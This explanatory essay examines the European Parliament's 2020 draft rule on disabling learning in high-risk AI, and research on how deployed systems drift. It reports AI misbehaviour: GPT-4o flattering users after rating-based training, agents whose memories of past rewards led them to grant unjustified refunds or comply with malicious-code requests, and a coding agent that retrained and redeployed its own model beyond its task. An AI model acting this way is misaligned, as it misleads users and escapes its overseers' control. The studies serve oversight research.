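# Human oversight of AI systems that learn in use, and how to disable learning that breaches ethical principles

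## What the European Parliament asked for

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union (EU), adopted a resolution on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and related technologies by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Parliament has no general power to propose EU laws, so the resolution asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one and attached a full draft regulation. Under the draft, people would have oversight of any high-risk AI system at all times, and would be able to switch off a function that broke the rules and return the system to an earlier, safe condition.

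Human oversight is hardest to arrange for a system that keeps learning after release. Such a system can pass every test at release and break the rules three months later, even though no one has modified it.

The draft never became law. The law firm Stibbe explains in *Law and AI (part 2)* that Parliament aimed to influence the Commission's proposal, which followed in April 2021 and led to the EU AI Act. But the draft was an unusually direct attempt to write an off-switch into legislation, and its wording already shows most of the difficulties with the idea.

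### How a model learns, before release and after

Most AI systems are built around a *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, a lender might use a model to decide on loan applications. The input is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in the same job. The output is an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. In the simplest model of this kind, each item of information has a number, called a *weight*, that determines how much it counts. A large language model has billions of weights, which serve the same purpose.

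Training means finding good weights by repeated correction. The lender starts with old loans whose outcomes it knows. The model makes a prediction for each loan, and a program compares the prediction with the outcome and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Suppose the weight on "same job for two years" is 0.5, and the model gave an applicant with that record an 80% chance of repaying, but the applicant defaulted. Under logistic regression trained by gradient descent, a standard method, with a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.42, where 0 stands for a default, so a steady job now counts for a little less. The program repeats this over thousands of loans until the predictions stop improving.

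The result is a file of numbers, which the lender can copy, date and store. Loading the copy later restores the model as it was, provided the surrounding software has not changed. Engineers call this a *rollback*, and it can return an AI system to a "previous state" only if somebody saved that state.

Conventionally, training ends before release. The lender tests the finished model and deploys it, and the weights stay fixed until the maker issues a new version. This is called a *locked system*. A system can instead have a *self-learning function*, a part that changes the system's later behaviour based on what it encounters in use. An *update* is any lasting change in the system's behaviour, whoever or whatever makes it.

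Suppose the lender chooses to let its model learn. During the week, the model scores applications, and the lender grants or refuses loans based on the scores. Every Sunday night, a program retrains the model on the latest paid and missed instalments. The new weights go into use on Monday morning without anyone reviewing them first. The model is learning from its own results, since the only repayments on record are from people it approved. By April, the model that the lender tested in January has been updated a dozen times, so the January test results describe weights that are no longer in use.

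### The wording of the draft

The clauses on control appear in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which the Committee on Legal Affairs tabled for the plenary vote. They apply only to high-risk technologies, meaning those that match both a high-risk sector and a high-risk use listed in an annex. The lender's model meets both conditions because the annex lists "Finance, banking, insurance" as a sector and "Granting loans" as a use.

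Under Article 7, the general provision on oversight, developers and users must build and run high-risk systems in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time", though the drafters did not define "full". They must also let people regain full control "when needed", including through "the altering or halting of those technologies".

Article 8(1) is a list of safety features. Point (b) requires developers and users to have "a fall-back plan", and to act on it, when safety or security is at risk. A *fallback* is whatever simpler or earlier means of operating takes over when a function goes off; for the lender it might be a fixed scorecard, or loan officers with a telephone. Point (g) is the disabling clause proper. It must be possible "for the functionalities concerned to be temporarily disabled", and for the system "to revert to a previous state restoring safe functionalities". The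 *trigger*, meaning the condition that starts the disabling, is non-compliance with the safety features in points (a) to (g). Besides the fall-back plan, those features are security against attack, reliable and reproducible performance, accuracy, explainability, and telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. (Point (g) thus refers to itself, presumably by a slip.)

A system that learns in use could hardly meet the demand for reproducibility without keeping many saved versions of its weights, although the drafters never mentioned saved versions. For example, a lender can reproduce a refusal from the second week of March only if it still has that week's weights.

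Two recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no duties) cover the same subject in different words. Under recital 10, the technical complexity of AI systems should never prevent a deployer or user from being able to "trigger a fail-safe shutdown, alter or halt their operation", or return to an earlier safe state. This applies as soon as compliance with EU law or the draft's ethical principles "is at risk", before any breach has happened. Recital 16 is closer to Article 8, except that people should be able to disable the function *or* revert, where the article has *and*.

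Parliament kept the disabling clause in the text it adopted in plenary. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), a summary of that text, describes it as "temporary deactivation restoring safe functionality".

### The press release and the articles

Earlier that month, after the committee approved the report by 20 votes to none with 4 abstentions, the European Parliament described the demand rather differently in a press release, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. It said that AI that can improve itself should allow for human oversight. If using one of the AI's functions would seriously breach ethical principles and be "potentially dangerous for people", then "the self-learning capacities should be disabled and revert to operating safely".

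| Text | Systems covered | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 10 | All AI | Compliance with EU law or the draft's principles and obligations is at risk | Shut down, alter, halt or revert |
| Recital 16 | High-risk | Failure to meet the safety features | Disable the function or revert |
| Article 7(2) | High-risk | "When needed" | Alter or halt |
| Article 8(1)(b) | High-risk | A safety or security risk | Fall-back plan and action |
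| Article 8(1)(g) | High-risk | Failure to meet the listed safety features | Disable the function for a time and revert |
| Press release | AI that learns | Serious breach of ethical principles and potential danger to people | Disable the learning and return to safe operation |

The articles never mention machine learning. In an explanatory statement attached to the European Parliament's report, the rapporteur claimed to have covered the evolution of technology "through machine-learning or deep-learning", but the articles cover it only by treating all high-risk systems alike. Article 8(1)(g) therefore applies to a credit model that was faulty from its first day and does not learn in use, although the remedy in the press release would not help because there is no learning to disable. The press release does cover a music service that retrains nightly, but the article does not, because music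 recommendation is not on the high-risk list.

The two versions also differ in what the lender would switch off. Under the press release's wording, it would stop the Sunday retraining. Under Article 8(1)(g), it would disable "the functionalities concerned", which could be either the retraining or the automatic refusal of applications. The difference matters to applicants because, if the weights are already faulty by the time someone notices, a lender that stops only the retraining will keep those weights and go on refusing the same people.

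The press release and Article 8(1)(g) also set different triggers. Suppose that by April the model has learned to mark down applicants from certain postcodes and, as a result, refuses members of one ethnic minority. Most people would call that a serious breach of ethical principles, but the press release also requires that it be "potentially dangerous for people". That is doubtful, since a refused loan is a harm but not what people ordinarily call a danger. Article 8(1)(g) sets no threshold of seriousness or danger, so in principle a missing notice to users is enough to trigger it. Yet it may not cover the postcode case either, because the ban on discrimination is in Article 9, outside the list of safety features, and a model can discriminate while being secure, reproducible and quite accurate about who repays. A lawyer could argue that point (g) covers discrimination because it opens with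 "in accordance with Article 6", and Article 6 forbids breaches of the draft's ethical principles generally. Or the lender could rely on Article 7(2) and halt the system because halting is "needed". Neither route is entirely clear, even though this is probably the most predictable way for a credit model to go wrong.

Finally, the press release says that the learning should be disabled, while Article 8(1)(g) requires only that disabling it be possible. A lender could install a working switch, watch the model fail, leave the switch alone and still satisfy point (g), although it would be in breach of whichever safety feature had failed. The drafters set no deadline and did not name the person who must decide.

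### Four remedies that the draft runs together

Together, these provisions describe four ways to deal with a misbehaving system: shut it down, alter it, disable one function, or revert to an earlier version. (Halting, which Article 7 and recital 10 both mention, is a shutdown or a pause depending on how long it lasts.) These have quite different effects on a system that learns, though the drafters treated them as much the same.

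Suppose the lender's model starts to go wrong in week 9 and an employee notices in week 14. Shutting it down ends the unfair refusals immediately but also stops all other decisions, so applicants wait until people or a simpler system can take over. This is expensive for a lender but fairly safe. Shutting down software that is steering a car would be neither safe nor simple, so a shutdown is "fail-safe" only if the system has a safe state to stop in.

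Altering the model means changing part of it while it stays in service, for example by deleting the postcode from its inputs. This is quick, and lending can continue. But the alteration is itself an update, and one made under time pressure is probably poorly tested. Other inputs may also contain much of the same information as the postcode.

Disabling the retraining freezes the model in its week 14 state, including its faults. Reverting restores the week 8 weights, if the lender kept them and can work out that week 8 was the last good week. Reverting also discards anything the model learned correctly after week 8, such as how to respond to a rise in unemployment.

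Here the "and" in Article 8(1)(g) is better than the "or" in recital 16, because the lender has to both stop the retraining and revert to an earlier model to remove the fault. If it only stops the retraining, the fault remains, and if it only reverts to week 8, the restored model will be retrained on the same repayment records the following Sunday and may well develop the same fault. The drafters wrote "temporarily" but set no condition for switching the learning on again. They also assumed that some previous state was safe, which will not be true if the fault was in the model from January.

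### Earlier guidance, and an objection

These ideas had already appeared in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body set up by the Commission. The guidelines set out seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight, which *Recital 27* of the AI Act refers to as "non-binding" principles. They came with a list of questions for organisations, including whether a self-learning system had more specific mechanisms of control, and whether there was a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely.

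The group published its revised questions in July 2020, three months before the resolution, as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It kept both questions, and also asked about "tested failsafe fallback plans" and a mechanism for judging when a system has changed enough to need a new safety review. The lender ought to make that judgment every Monday.

Article 7 also leaves open what kind of oversight it requires. The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguished three kinds. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A human *on the loop* can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it, if at all. One manager with the authority to withdraw the credit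 model would count as a human in command, but it is unclear whether that amounts to "full human oversight at any time".

The list is confusing about learning. In its glossary, the group equated "self-learning" with self-supervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in training data without supervision. That describes how a model learns, not whether it keeps learning after release. By this definition the lender's model is not self-learning, even though it changes every week, because it trains on loans already marked as repaid or defaulted. A locked language model could qualify even though it no longer learns. The group covered learning in use in the chapter on robustness, where it used the term "online continual learning" and asked whether the organisation had considered that a system might learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function".

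A questionnaire also covers a system only as it is on the day people fill it in. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) reviews SHAPES, a European project whose teams applied the list to AI tools for healthcare and ageing. The teams typically assessed the systems at specific points in time, while the systems kept evolving, and found it difficult to take later changes in behaviour or data into account. The paper relies on earlier accounts of the pilots rather than new data, but the lender's January test had the same problem.

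In the preamble to the resolution, Parliament conceded that ethical guidance "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly", which was its reason for wanting a law. The day after the vote, two digital-rights organisations, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, complained in *Attention EU regulators* (2020) that the resolution drew "absolutely no red lines", meaning outright bans, even for the most harmful uses of AI. Their main example was biometric surveillance of public spaces, which Parliament had asked to be proportionate without concluding that some forms of it never can be. They also objected that transparency duties limited to high-risk systems leave the rest unwatched, and that Parliament treated discrimination as something that could be repaired by "de-biasing" datasets. They welcomed the principle of human agency and democratic oversight, and noted that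 the resolution left room for bans later.

The charge that Parliament was relying on ethics alone is a little unfair, because it had attached a draft of binding obligations. The two organisations were right about red lines, and their point has implications for the disabling clause that they did not draw out. Disabling a function and restoring an earlier version makes sense when the use is legitimate but the system has gone wrong, as with the lender. Restoring an earlier version does not answer an objection to the use itself. If a city restores last month's weights in its face-recognition cameras, for example, it is still using face recognition.

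## How a deployed system goes on changing, and how that goes wrong

The lender's model learns by retraining, so everything it learns is stored in its weights. Other systems keep what they learn in a file of notes, or in small programs they write and reuse. Where a system stores what it has learned largely determines whether anyone can disable that learning without disabling the rest of the system.

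Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, set out the possible places in a short formula. They studied *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task in steps, for example by searching the web, running code and sending messages. An agent's changeable parts are θ = (M, mem, T, W). M is the language model with its weights, mem is the memory, T is the set of tools (programs that the agent can run), and W is the workflow, meaning the order in which the parts work and pass results to one another. After each task there is a record τ of what the agent did and some feedback r, and an *evolution function* f produces the new parts:

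θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

In the lender's case, f is the Sunday-night program, τ is the week's lending decisions, and r is the record of instalments paid and missed. Only M changes. A locked system has no f, so its θ stays the same no matter how many tasks it performs.

Designers choose f to improve some measure of performance over many tasks, and nothing in the formula protects a property that the measure leaves out. For example, if r contains only repayments, the lender's model can become unfair to applicants even when f works as intended.

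### Telling learning from other changes

A deployed system can also get worse without learning anything, because the world around it changes. Suppose the lender had locked its model in January and a large local employer closed in March. The model would still give a steady job the same weight, and more of the people it approved would default. The lender can check whether the model has changed by scoring a January application again in April, since a locked model gives the same score both times. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the comparison requires many answers to each question. Disabling the learning would not help in this case, but retraining might well fix the problem.

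A maker's ordinary new release also changes the score of the January application, but someone at the company decided to issue it and had the chance to test it first. An update from a self-learning function takes effect without anyone deciding to issue it.

An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees responds to the room's temperature all day, but it does not learn, because its rule never changes. If the owner turns the dial to 18, that isn't learning either, because the owner changed the rule. Some thermostats also record when people adjust the dial and use the record to work out a heating schedule. That is a self-learning function even if it only calculates a few averages and can do little harm, because the definition depends on how a system changes, not on how clever or dangerous it is.

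A chatbot with a notes file is harder to classify. According to the MIT EECS news article *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, a deployed language model is static, and what a user tells it today is gone when the next conversation starts. Earlier messages affect later replies within a conversation, but this is not an update because the effect ends with the conversation. Now suppose the chatbot writes notes after each conversation and a program gives them to the model at the start of the next one. The weights don't change, yet the same question may get a different answer next week. This system learns in use, but an inspector who compared only the weights would conclude that it does not. If the user writes the notes herself, the file is closer to the thermostat's dial.

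The difference between self-learning and ordinary releases is a matter of degree. A music recommender that retrains every night on the day's clicks has fixed weights on any given day, but a scheduled program releases each new version and nobody looks at it. It would be a stretch for its owner to call it a locked system with 365 releases a year. That description would be fairer if an employee compared the new model with the old one every morning and sometimes refused it, though how much fairer would depend on how closely the employee looked.

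### Tay, and learning from live conversation

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler and blaming the September 11 attacks on George W. Bush. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. On 25 March the company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about drugs, got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and went offline again.

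The rate works out at about 100 tweets a minute, far more than a person could read, let alone approve. Microsoft could delete tweets afterwards or shut the system down. The accident on 30 March also showed that someone can switch a system back on by mistake after it has been shut down.

The evidence that Tay learned bad behaviour from its users is weaker than its fame as the standard example suggests. Microsoft did tell reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, quoted a Tay developer who had said on launch day that conversation made it better at responding. However, Walker also described a much simpler fault. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next, and people soon began dictating the most offensive things they could think of. Fortune also attributed at least part of the problem to repetition.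 Repeating a sentence is not learning, because a system can do it without retaining anything from the sentence.

Some of the offensive tweets had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay could have learned that answer from Twitter, or it could have come from the text Microsoft used to build Tay. Asking the same question at launch and again that evening would have been the way to find out, but outsiders could no longer do that once Tay was offline.

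Each explanation calls for a different repair. If Tay was only repeating users' words, Microsoft needed to delete one command. If Tay had learned from users, Microsoft needed to erase what it learned after launch. But if the fault came from the original training text, going back to the launch version would not have removed it.

### GPT-4o, and retraining on user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company published an unusually candid account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

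OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

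An added signal can reverse the order of two answers even if neither answer changes. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins:

- frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If the main signal counts for only 60%, the totals become 0.64 and 0.72, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes the changes in the update had a similar effect, together weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

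The update went through several kinds of test before release, and most of the results were good. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user, whereas here the user was the person at risk. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test partly measured how well the model did what the new signal had just trained it to do. I think this is the most useful detail in the account, because the same mistake is easy to make with any system that learns from ratings.

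Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm quickly but did not change the weights. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users came first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that by then users, AI experts and former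 executives had been complaining publicly, including about cases in which the model supported delusions.

So the flattering model was in use for about five days. The product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI still had the earlier version, and rolling back to it worked.

The GPT-4o update had the same loop as the lender's Sunday retraining, in which users' reactions change the weights and the new weights affect how users react next. The difference is that the update was, strictly speaking, an ordinary release. People at OpenAI tested it and chose to issue it, and they made the wrong decision on the evidence they had.

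### Memory, with the weights left alone

An agent can change its behaviour without any retraining if it has an *external memory*, a store of notes or past cases that it reads back later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe one step of such an agent as

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, π is the language model, whose weights are fixed, and M(x) is the few entries that a program selects from the memory M because they seem relevant. The model receives the task and these entries as one input and produces the output y. Since π never changes, any lasting change in behaviour must come from a change in the contents of M.

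A memory of harmless work can make an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had the agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. Then they gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the strategies in its input. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (With the strategies, the remaining quarter were neither refusals nor successes.) The paper's introduction describes the drop in refusals as 45%, meaning 45 percentage points.

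The same researchers also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and put ten test questions to it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single simulation with ten questions per check, so the exact curve means little, but the refund recorded in the logs is a plausible cause of the collapse. The pattern is a problem for anyone who checks a learning system on a schedule, because a check at round 50 would have found nothing.

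A larger test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a user has been shot, and the agent reassures him and suggests deep breathing because its memory contains past cases in which reassurance earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, put past success ahead of the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. However, the researchers wrote these memories by hand to suggest the wrong shortcut. The result is therefore good evidence that a misleading memory can steer a capable model, but not of how often such memories would build up in ordinary use.

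Zhao and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, either browsing websites or doing simulated housework, and were then given harmful requests. All seven models they tested became less safe. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, for five of them.

| Model | Browser, before | Browser, after | Household, before | Household, after |
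|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

To test whether the harm came from the content of the memories or just from the longer input, the researchers removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. In a second experiment, where the memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o's rate on the browser test rose from 37% to 51% with memories but only to 38% with padding. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 22% with memories and stayed at 17% with padding. The content of the memories almost certainly caused the harm.

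The researchers then read cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. Most of the memories behind them were instructions for getting things done, such as how to light something in the kitchen or how to open a container and put an object in it. These memories contain nothing about when to stop, so they make the model more likely to act. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless on its own, and safety kept declining in runs of over 800 steps.

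The household figures look worse than they are. In some of the flipped cases, the agent had been safe only because it couldn't complete the task, and the memory mainly taught it the correct output format so that it could finish. This was the main cause in 39% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's flipped household cases, compared with 9% on the browser test.

Storing refusals as well as successes helped, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests. Shao and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, telling the model to treat its memories as references and decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

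In both of these studies, the harm arose without an attacker. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of the memory is wrong from the start. It used 108 question-and-answer cases in areas such as health, finance and food safety, and 83 cases in which an agent uses tools like email. Each memory mixed correct entries with misleading ones, most of which were nearly right but left out a warning. The agent went through three rounds of related tasks, and its answers went into the memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

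On the questions, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 88.9% of the time in the first round. By the third, the rate was 91.7% without the biased user and 94.0% with one. Qwen3-235B stayed at 76.9% without the biased user and rose to 83.1% with one. Agents that worked without any memory were significantly safer. The researchers present all this as evidence of gradual drift, but on the questions most of the unsafe answers already appear in round one, before the agent has added anything. The later increase comes mainly from the biased feedback. The tool-using cases fit the researchers' account better, since GPT-4o's rate there rose from 81.9% to 91.6% without a biased user.

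### Tools and workflows

Agents can also keep what they learn as software. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, that called for a small program. They then gave the agents a similar task where careless reuse of that program would be dangerous. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. Sometimes the program had a security flaw, and sometimes it was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

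Agents were even worse at vetting external code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. With a one-sentence instruction to assess the code's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time but still let almost a third through.

The workflow result is perhaps the most surprising, since neither the model nor its memory changed. A program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent to improve its results on ordinary programming exercises. The best arrangement looked innocuous. The agent wrote three answers independently, then combined them into one. It had refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code before the change, but refused only 5.6% afterwards. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for malware requests was often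 the most harmful.

### Systems that change their own weights

Systems can also train themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, one model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them, without outside data, and a program checks the solutions by running the code. Shao and colleagues ran it on two models with 7 billion parameters (roughly, weights) each and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined steadily, unlike the sudden collapse of the refund agent. It fell even when the model's problems contained nothing harmful.

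In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model learn from new information by writing its own training material. The model restates a text in several ways and can also choose settings for the training. Ordinary training on this material then changes the model's weights, so they store facts that another chatbot might keep in a notes file.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues asked a language model to change its own weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems and a limited number of trial runs. The software blocked all the usual training methods, so the model had to work out its own faults and write a short program to change the weights.

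In one session, four out of five of its answers had run out of space before reaching a conclusion, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers. (An internal state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers.) It tried several edits to the late layers, tested them and dropped them because they made things worse. Then it turned to layer 8 and averaged the states over 20 answers of each type. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u. Finally, it reduced by 5% what that layer writes in that direction:

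W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

where W is one of the layer's two output matrices. On 490 problems that the model had never seen, its accuracy went from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The larger gain came from a second series of eight sessions, which added a check on reserved problems before the model could submit an edit. In five sessions the model withdrew without changing anything. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers, and accuracy on the 490 problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. This is the 6.6-point gain in the paper's abstract, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points. The result looks solid because the researchers fixed the test in advance and reported all eight sessions. Fewer answers ran out of space after the edit, so at least part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers.

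I am less convinced by the claim that the model "keeps getting better". Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points happened to come in rising order. In the opposite order, the same edits would have left the model in use at 57.8%. The check on reserved problems could not have prevented this, because the worst and best edits showed the same 2.5-point gain on it.

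Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy. Fan and colleagues want people to evaluate every new version for safety as well as performance, and to confirm it before use. That seems like the minimum, given what happened to safety under Absolute Zero.

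The researchers also asked the 27B model to repair a copy of itself in which they had overwritten part of one layer with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The model found the fault and raised the copy's score to 33.0% without using the original weights. The undamaged model scored 58.5% on the same problems, so the repair was impressive but partial, and loading a saved copy of the original would have restored the full score.

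*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a system that, unlike those in the experiments above, was not built to change itself. One model powered both a software application and the coding agent that maintained it. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent traced the fault to the model, retrained it and put the new version into service, without being asked to train or replace anything. The change then reached everything that ran on that model, including future copies of the agent.

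This was a controlled experiment, and agents did not always do it. They proposed retraining more often when the tools for it were readily available, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. They were also less reliable at completing the whole replacement than at proposing it. But Irregular found that such an update can have lasting side effects that are hard to characterise fully, including the loss of refusals the model had learned earlier. Under the wording of the Parliament's press release, an owner would have to disable "the self-learning capacities", but the owner of this system would have said it had none. The ability came from ordinary permissions to train and deploy models.

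### What can be switched off separately

Once the learning has stopped, how hard it is to remove what the system has already learned depends on where the change went.

| Where the change is | What is left once learning stops | How to take it out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Old notes that the model still reads | Disconnect or clear the memory |
| Tools | Programs the agent has already written | Delete them |
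| Workflow | The new order of steps | Restore the old order |
| Weights | A changed model | Load an earlier copy |

Memory is the easiest kind of learning to disable, because disconnecting it removes M(x) from Zhao and colleagues' formula and leaves the original model with the original task. Their padding experiment comes close to testing this, and on the browser tasks the attack success rate fell almost to its starting level. The refund agent could still answer customers without its memory, but it would lose anything useful it had learned about them. Disconnecting the memory needs to stop the agent from reading notes as well as writing them. If the agent only stops adding notes, it will keep using the one about refunds and high ratings.

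Clearing an agent's notes removes what it learned only while the lessons are stored nowhere else. If the agent has written a program based on its notes, the program remains after the notes are cleared. If the owner trains the model on the notes, as in the work of Zweiger and colleagues, the lesson enters the weights, and deleting the notes no longer removes it.

A change in the weights usually can't be undone separately from other changes. Fan and colleagues' model is an exception, because each of its edits is a short program that someone can read and reverse. If raising a setting by 0.5 in 48 layers turns out to be a mistake, the owner can lower it again. Normal training leaves no such record. Every Sunday the lender's program adjusts all the weights together, so the same update may contain both a sensible response to rising unemployment and a prejudice against certain postcodes. The lender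 can go back to an earlier file and lose both, or keep the new weights and try to train the prejudice out. When Shao and colleagues tried extra safety training on a model that had taught itself with Absolute Zero, the share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the model taught itself.

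## What counts as an ethical breach, and how a monitor can detect one

Nobody will repair the lender's model until someone notices that it has gone wrong. A single refusal is weak evidence of a fault, because the applicant may have too much debt, so the fault only appears in the pattern of many decisions. A *monitor* is a component that checks a running system's behaviour against a stated condition. For the lender, the difficult part is stating the condition.

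### From a principle to a trigger

A program cannot check whether a lender discriminates until someone has turned the principle into something it can calculate.

| Step | In the lender's case | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Non-discrimination | Which principles apply |
| Rule | Do not approve one ethnic group much less often than another | Which groups to compare |
| Measurable property | The majority's approval rate minus the minority's | Which measure of fairness to use |
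| Threshold | 5 percentage points | How large a gap to permit |
| Monitor | A program that counts approvals and estimates the gap | How much evidence to demand |

The trigger is then that the monitor has established a gap of more than 5 points.

In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) cover part of this table for developers who want to certify their systems. Under the principle of fairness, they require a "bias analysis". Their example is a system that gives good credit scores to 85% of an ethnic majority and 50% of a minority, which they say "might indicate" a violation. They also mention the 80% rule, a common rule of thumb that the lower approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher one.

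Suppose the lender's model approves 62% of the majority and 50% of the minority. The gap is 12 points, more than twice the permitted 5. But the minority's approval rate is 81% of the majority's, so the model passes the 80% rule. Both tests are reasonable readings of the same principle.

The monitor also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to, which the lender may not have collected. Corrêa and Mönig point out that EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as consent. A lender that doesn't collect this data can still discriminate through postcodes, but will find the discrimination harder to notice.

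### How much evidence a breach takes

Approval rates vary by luck, so an observed gap of 12 points does not prove a true gap of more than 5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin of error for each group:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of decisions in the group and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 4.3 points. The margins of the two groups add up, so the gap is 12 points, give or take 8.6. It could be as small as 3.4 points, which the lender permits. After 4,000 decisions per group, the gap is 12 points, give or take 4.3. Now it is at least 7.7 points, and the monitor has established a breach. (Each margin holds with 95% probability, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

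People suffer harm while the evidence accumulates. By the time the model has assessed 4,000 minority applicants, it has refused 480 more of them than it would have at the majority's approval rate.

The lender could instead act whenever the data fail to rule out a breach, which would be closer to the "at risk" wording of recital 10 in the Parliament's draft. But a new system would always fail this test, because even with an observed gap of zero, the lender would need about 3,000 decisions per group to bring the combined margin below 5 points. A sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for more drastic remedies. Stopping the Sunday retraining causes little disruption, so the lender could do that on suspicion alone but require proof before withdrawing the model.

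### Checking again and again

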